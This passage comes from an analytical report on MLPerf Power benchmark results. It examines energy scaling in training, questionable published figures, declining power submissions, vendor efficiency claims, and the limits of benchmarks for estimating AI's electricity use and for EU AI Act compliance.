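or 4.6 with the unrounded times. Energy rose less, by 3.8 times, because average power per server fell by 17% (4.6 × 0.83 ≈ 3.8).

GPUs spend more of their time exchanging data and waiting for each other in a large cluster than in a small one. A waiting GPU draws less power than a busy one, but it does no useful work with that power. Average direct-current power per server, excluding the network, fell from 6.7 kilowatts in the smallest run to 4.7 in the largest. The network then added 0.9 kilowatts per server.

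Firmus estimated the network power instead of measuring it. It describes assigning each run a share of the switches, at 1,610 watts per switch. The single-server run has no network power. If the true network power in the largest run were half the assigned amount, the energy would have risen 3.5 times instead of 3.8, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this estimate.

Most of the time saving took relatively little extra energy. Going from 8 to 64 GPUs saved 23.7 minutes and used an extra 8.5 megajoules, or about 0.4 megajoules per minute saved. Going from 64 to 512 saved only 3.3 more minutes and used another 25.9 megajoules, or nearly 8 megajoules per minute saved.

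The energy penalty for training on more GPUs varies between workloads, and GPU-hours don't predict it well. In Firmus's results for the image classifier ResNet-50, going from 8 to 64 GPUs raised GPU-hours by about 53%, slightly more than Llama 2's 49%, but raised energy use by only about 40%, compared with 70% for Llama 2. The ResNet servers' average power fell from 6.9 to 4.3 kilowatts, a much larger drop than for Llama 2.

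Larger jobs can also make better use of a large cluster than a two-minute fine-tuning test. In *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* (IEEE Spectrum), Genkina reported that performance reached 90% of the ideal in the 2025 test based on Llama 3.1 405B, where the systems had 512 to 8,192 GPUs. At that level, GPU-hours rise by only 11%, so the 3.8-fold increase does not apply to the training of large models in general.

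Speed results can sometimes put a limit on energy use even when nobody measured it. In June 2026 NVIDIA reported finishing the Llama 2 fine-tuning test in 0.4 minutes on 512 newer GPUs, 5.3 times as fast as Sustainable Metal Cloud's 512. The newer system would have used more energy only if it drew more than 5.3 times as much power, or about 3.8 kilowatts per GPU with everything included. The GB200 cluster's planners allowed about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU for a whole rack, so the newer system almost certainly used less energy, though we can't tell how much less without a power measurement.

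### Two implausible figures

Genkina reported that Lenovo's 2025 fine-tuning run on two Blackwell GPUs used 6.11 gigajoules, or 1,698 kilowatt-hours, roughly enough to heat a small home for a winter. The conversion is right, but the energy figure is far too high for a fine-tuning run on two GPUs. It is 3.6 times what Sustainable Metal Cloud reported for its GPT-3 test on 512 GPUs.

The run time gives a stronger check. In the same round, NVIDIA completed the same test in 11.14 minutes on eight Blackwell GPUs. A system would have to draw 9.1 megawatts to use 6.11 gigajoules in that time. Two GPUs would take about 45 minutes if the test scaled perfectly, and each would have to draw more than a megawatt to use that much energy. At 1,200 watts each, the higher power limit in the GB200 study, they would need a month to use it.

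A figure of 6.11 megajoules would make sense. Over 11.14 minutes, that is an average of 9.1 kilowatts, which is believable for a complete eight-GPU server. It is also about half the energy that Sustainable Metal Cloud's eight H100s used in a run 2.6 times as long.

The number of GPUs looks wrong too. Lenovo (2025) describes a cluster of 32 H200 GPUs and a single server with eight Blackwell GPUs, but no two-GPU system. The H200 cluster took 6.94 minutes, so 6.11 megajoules would mean an average of only 3.7 kilowatts for each of its four servers, which seems too low. The eight-GPU Blackwell server fits the energy figure much better.

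The most likely explanation is that someone confused megajoules with gigajoules, which would make the published figure a thousand times too large. These calculations don't prove that, but comparing Lenovo's row in MLCommons' table with the power logs for the run would settle it. If the units were confused, the run used about 1.7 kilowatt-hours, as much as a two-kilowatt heater uses in 51 minutes.

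Tschand and colleagues' figures for their smallest model, an autoencoder that detects anomalies, have a similar problem. They report that it uses 20 millijoules per inference on the reference hardware for MLPerf Tiny, and describe this as the lowest in the category. They also report that ResNet uses 321.7 times as much energy in the data-centre test as in the tiny one. Dividing the data-centre figure of 8.7 millijoules by 321.7 gives 27 microjoules for the tiny ResNet. The autoencoder would then use 740 times as much energy as ResNet, which is a larger model.

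Different hardware could explain part of the gap, since the reference board may be much less efficient than the chip behind the ResNet figure. Even so, 20 millijoules looks too high for a microcontroller. The autoencoder needs about 265,000 multiplications. A hypothetical 100-megahertz chip that took ten clock cycles per multiplication would finish in 26.5 milliseconds. It would have to draw 0.75 watts to use 20 millijoules in that time, but chips in this category typically draw milliwatts.

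An autoencoder energy of 20 microjoules would be more consistent with the ResNet figure, but the study includes no measurement to confirm it. An individual MLPerf Tiny submission is a better source for the autoencoder's energy because the hardware is known.

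## What the results can contribute to debates about AI's energy use

Few companies now submit power measurements to MLPerf, so there are almost no official efficiency figures for the newest AI hardware. The existing results can help test a vendor's claim or supply one number in a larger estimate, but they can't show how much electricity AI uses in total.

### How many results there are

The announcements of the inference rounds show a steep fall.

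| Inference round | Date | Power data announced | Size of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | April 2021 | 862 or 864 results | 1,994 performance results |
| v2.1 | September 2022 | 2,400 measurements | 5,300 performance results |
| v4.1 | August 2024 | 31 results from three systems | 964 performance results |
| v5.1 | September 2025 | Two submissions | 27 organisations |
| v6.0 | April 2026 | None mentioned | 24 organisations |
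| v6.1 | September 2026 | None mentioned | 30 organisations |

MLCommons gave two counts of power results for the first round, 862 in its subtitle and 864 in the text. The v2.1 figures come from Russell's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference* (2022). The number of power results was still rising in April 2023, when MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference Delivers Power Efficiency and Performance Gains* reported a 50% increase. By August 2024 there were only 31, according to insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark*. That is about 3% of the number of performance results, compared with 43% in the first round. The two power submissions in 2025 came from Lenovo, for a data-centre system, and GATEOverflow, for an edge system, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*.

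In training, Lenovo's was the only power submission in June 2025, which, as Genkina pointed out, made comparison between companies impossible.

The 2026 announcements don't mention any power submissions. Kanter (2026), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, lists the new tests and participants but no power results. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) notes that MLCommons' release for that round has no energy figures. MLCommons (2026) reported 95 systems from 24 organisations in Training v6.0, again without mentioning power. Koparkar's account of Training v6.1 in November covers only speed, though the participants it names include Firmus and Krai, which have both measured power before. The announcements may have left out some power submissions, but MLCommons would probably have mentioned new ones, since in 2025 it thanked both power submitters by name and invited others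 to join them.

These counts use different units. A result is one test on one system, and a submission is everything that an organisation enters for a round. The three systems in v4.1 produced about ten power results each. According to the announcements, versions 1.0 and 2.1 alone had more than 3,200 power results in total, but Tschand and colleagues analysed 1,841 from all categories in the MLPerf Power paper. They presumably left some out or counted them differently.

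The number of results probably fell more steeply than the number of participating companies. Cutress noted that Krai supplied most of the power data in the first round, and Krai was still helping Qualcomm and HPE with their entries in 2022. A few testers could have produced most of the early results, in which case the count would have fallen sharply when they stopped.

### Why companies leave power out

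Companies have said more about why they measure power than about why they don't, so their reasons for not measuring it have to be inferred. Firmus explained its decision to measure power by arguing that transparency about all of AI's costs is the only route to real efficiency.

Cost is the obvious obstacle to submitting power results. A submission needs extra equipment, a signed software licence and more staff time, and a system that fills several racks is hard to meter. Submitting also carries a commercial risk, because a company that tunes its machine for top speed must publish how much energy it uses when tuned that way. The company can avoid this risk by making a second, more efficient entry, but that takes more work.

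The strongest reason not to submit a measurement may be that a company can advertise its efficiency using its own power figures and get as much publicity as it would with a measured result.

### NVIDIA's tenfold claim

In November 2026 NVIDIA said that its new Vera Rubin system delivered more than ten times the throughput per watt of its predecessor, GB300, when running the language model Kimi K3. The figure comes from the MLPerf Endpoints benchmark, and MLCommons had then verified only the GB300 result. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the benchmark's first demonstration version came out in March 2026, with submissions from AMD, Intel, Google, Krai and NVIDIA. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reported that NVIDIA had said it was driving the definition of the benchmark.

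The "operating power" that Koparkar gives for each system appears to be an allowance, not a measurement. NVIDIA (2026), the company's technical account of the same results, describes the comparison as throughput per kilowatt of "provisioned power". Provisioned power is the supply that an operator sets aside for a machine, and the machine may draw less. NVIDIA doesn't attribute the figures to MLPerf Power. In June 2026, MLCommons' results site, *MLPerf Endpoints*, had charts of throughput and response times but none of power.

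NVIDIA's footnote gives enough data to recalculate the ratio.

| | GB300 | Vera Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 48 | 32 | 0.67 |
| Simultaneous requests | 48 | 1,024 | 21.3 |
| Tokens per second | 2,210.4 | 41,414.2 | 18.7 |
| Stated power (kW) | 60 | 100.89 | 1.68 |
| Tokens per second per kW | 36.8 | 410.5 | 11.1 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio depends on the power figures. The GB300 system was handling only one request per accelerator, so it may have drawn well below its stated power. If it drew 60% of that figure and Vera Rubin drew 90% of its own, the gain would still be large, but 7.4 times instead of 11.1.

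The choice of test matters more. NVIDIA compared the systems at a minimum speed of 50 tokens per second for each user. GB300 could meet this only with few users, which left much of its capacity unused, while Vera Rubin could meet it with many. GB300 ran at 56.2 tokens per second, above the minimum, so it might have served a few more users and looked somewhat more efficient.

On the ordinary inference benchmark, the gap between the two systems is much smaller. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that Vera Rubin has up to 3.7 times the throughput of GB300 in Inference v6.1. Based on the power figures in the Endpoints footnote, each Vera Rubin accelerator has 2.5 times the power allowance of a GB300 accelerator. If the throughput comparison uses equal numbers of accelerators, Vera Rubin is only about 1.5 times as efficient. It can therefore look 1.5 or 11 times as efficient as GB300, depending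 on the workload and the response speed users need.

### Other vendors' claims

AMD's best-known efficiency figure for whole racks is a target it set in 2025: a twentyfold improvement between 2024 and 2030. The figure is a projection from AMD's product plans, since 2030 racks can't be measured yet.

AMD's claims from the 2026 training round concern speed. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, which collects submitters' own statements, AMD reports a 3.5-fold speed gain on the Llama 2 fine-tuning test from its MI300X chip to its MI355X. The newer chip is also rated for more power, 1,400 watts compared with 750. If both chips ran at their rated power, efficiency would have risen by a factor of 1.9. This estimate is rough at best because it relies on ratings and leaves out the rest of the server.

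In the same collection, HPE infers an energy saving from a time saving. It cut the time for the Llama 3.1 405B test on one GB300 rack from 475 minutes to 50 by changing the training settings, and says this "translates to 10X energy savings". The time fell by a factor of 9.5, but energy would fall by the same factor only if average power stayed constant. If the faster run drew 20% more power, energy would fall by a factor of 7.9. HPE attributes the gain to fitting the settings to the size of the cluster, so the 475-minute run was badly tuned, and a team that had already tuned its training would save much less.

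Krai observed power draws of about 510 watts for NVIDIA's GH200 and 700 watts for the H200, and found that the GH200 took 30–35% longer to do the same job. On these figures, the GH200 used 2–5% less energy. But Krai doesn't say how it took the readings or which components they covered, so they aren't a proper efficiency result. The small difference in energy could easily disappear once the whole server is included.

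### From a benchmark to a real service

MLCommons says its power group aims to evaluate efficiency and guide the design of systems. People who estimate AI's energy use often want other figures, such as the energy per query of a popular chatbot or the annual demand of a country's data centres. Deriving either from a benchmark result takes several steps.

The first is utilisation. A throughput benchmark keeps the machine busy, but a real service has quiet hours. Suppose a server draws 5 kilowatts when idle and 10 kilowatts when answering 100 questions per second, which is 100 joules per answer. At a fifth of full load, it might draw 6 kilowatts while answering 20 questions per second, which is 300 joules per answer.

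Operators also keep spare machines ready for sudden demand or breakdowns. If there is one idle server for every ten in use, it adds 25 joules to each answer. Cooling and other building overheads, at a PUE of 1.2, bring the total to 390 joules, almost four times the benchmark figure. Utilisation accounts for most of the increase in this example, although public debate often focuses on cooling.

Real workloads can differ even more from the test. In the coding and business tasks that NVIDIA describes for MLPerf Endpoints, the median amount of text the model has to take into account grows from about 30,000 tokens at its first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. One user request can set off many such responses. Other services use several models for each question. According to Digital Matters, the reference version of the document search test that MLCommons added in Inference v6.1 uses five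 models. A measurement of one language model answering one short question leaves out most of this work.

Estimating total energy use also requires the number of requests, which no hardware benchmark can supply. At 390 joules each, a billion requests a day would use about 40 gigawatt-hours a year, and ten billion would use about 400. An analyst who doesn't know which is closer gains little from measuring the server's energy use to within 1%. Manufacturing the hardware also uses energy, often in a different country from the data centre, so it may belong in an estimate of AI's global footprint but not in one of national electricity demand.

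### Measuring models and live services

Two other kinds of measurement fill some of these gaps. The ML.ENERGY Benchmark, from a group at the University of Michigan, compares generative AI models by running them with software that real services use and recording the energy used by the GPUs. Chung and colleagues described it in 2025, with results for 40 model designs. The benchmark makes it easier to see how the choice of model or settings changes energy use on the same hardware. In a 2026 follow-up, *Where Do the Joules Go?*, they found that differences in GPU utilisation alone could change energy use by a factor of three to five, similar to the difference in the invented server example above.

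ML.ENERGY's main weakness is that it covers only the GPUs. MLPerf Power includes the rest of the server, but its results depend on which companies choose to take part.

In 2025, Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured a live service instead, and reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. AI accelerators used 58% of this, host processors and memory 25%, idle machines 10% and data-centre overheads 8%. MLPerf Power would count the first two, about five-sixths of the total. In a well-run data centre, then, equipment outside the benchmark's boundary accounts for a modest part of the gap between benchmark results and energy use in service. Real workloads and partly loaded servers probably account for more of it.

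| | MLPerf Power | ML.ENERGY | Google's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Machines running the same model | Models and settings on the same GPUs | One service over time |
| Energy counted | Whole server, and network in training | GPUs | Servers, idle machines and building overheads |
| Workload | Fixed test | Fixed requests | Real users' prompts |
| Who measures | The company that enters the system | The researchers | The operator |

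Google's figure is the best of these for estimating the energy of an ordinary Gemini prompt in 2025, but it covers only text prompts and excludes training, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement. It also can't be used to calculate total energy use, because it is a median, and a small number of very long requests could use a large share of the energy without changing the median. Calculating the total would require the average energy per prompt and the number of prompts, and Google published neither.

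### Whether efficiency lowers total use

There is good precedent for efficiency holding down electricity use. Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the work done by the world's data centres rose about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use rose only 6%. Better servers helped, as did the move from small company server rooms to large, well-run data centres.

Data centres' electricity use has grown rapidly since then. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, more than double the 76 they used in 2018. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. Google says the energy used per median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, yet its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in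 2023.

Critics of efficiency claims often cite the rebound effect, in which efficiency makes a technology cheaper to run and people use it more. If a machine becomes twice as efficient and people then use it for three times as much work, energy use rises by half. The figures above are consistent with this effect, but they don't prove that efficiency caused the growth. People might have used more AI anyway because the models became more useful. Without the efficiency gains, the same amount of work would have needed far more electricity.

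The effect of better efficiency on total electricity use is easier to predict in a data centre that has reached the limit of its power supply. Koparkar presents efficiency as a way to serve more AI agents from a limited supply, not as a way to use less electricity. If an operator with 100 megawatts and plenty of customers buys machines that use half as much energy per token, it will probably sell twice as many tokens and still use 100 megawatts.

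While demand is growing this fast, efficiency is more likely to slow the growth in AI's electricity use than to reduce the total. An MLPerf Power result can support a claim that a new server does the same job with less energy, but showing that the server will cut a company's total consumption also requires evidence about how much more work the company will do.

### The EU AI Act

Tschand and colleagues suggest that MLPerf Power can help companies comply with Article 53 of the EU's AI Act. The article requires companies that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the EU market to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, this documentation must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A company that doesn't know this figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used.

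The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine providers began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The documentation duty doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

A published MLPerf result doesn't meet this duty, because it describes a machine running a standard test and the Act covers the provider's own model. Even when the model is the same, the test involves far less work than the full training run. In Training v6.0, the cloud company CoreWeave completed the Llama 3.1 405B test in 9.77 minutes on 4,096 GPUs, or about 670 GPU-hours. Meta reported using 30.84 million GPU-hours to train the model. Meta's GPUs were older, but even if each of CoreWeave's did ten times as much work per hour, the full training run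 would be more than 4,000 times as large as the test.

A hardware benchmark has even less use under the Commission's 2025 Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply. Providers that follow it report the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours. For inference, they report only the amount of computation needed for a stated task. The Code's reason is that the energy used depends on more than the model.

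The measurement method is more useful here than the published results. A provider with its own cluster could apply MLPerf's training method to a real training run, while one that rents its computers would need the cloud company to supply the readings. The EU AI Act accepts estimates, but Article 53 lets the Commission set detailed methods for measuring energy so that providers' figures are comparable and verifiable. If it does, MLPerf's training rules would be a reasonable starting point, though the Commission would have to decide how to treat cooling and failed or experimental runs.
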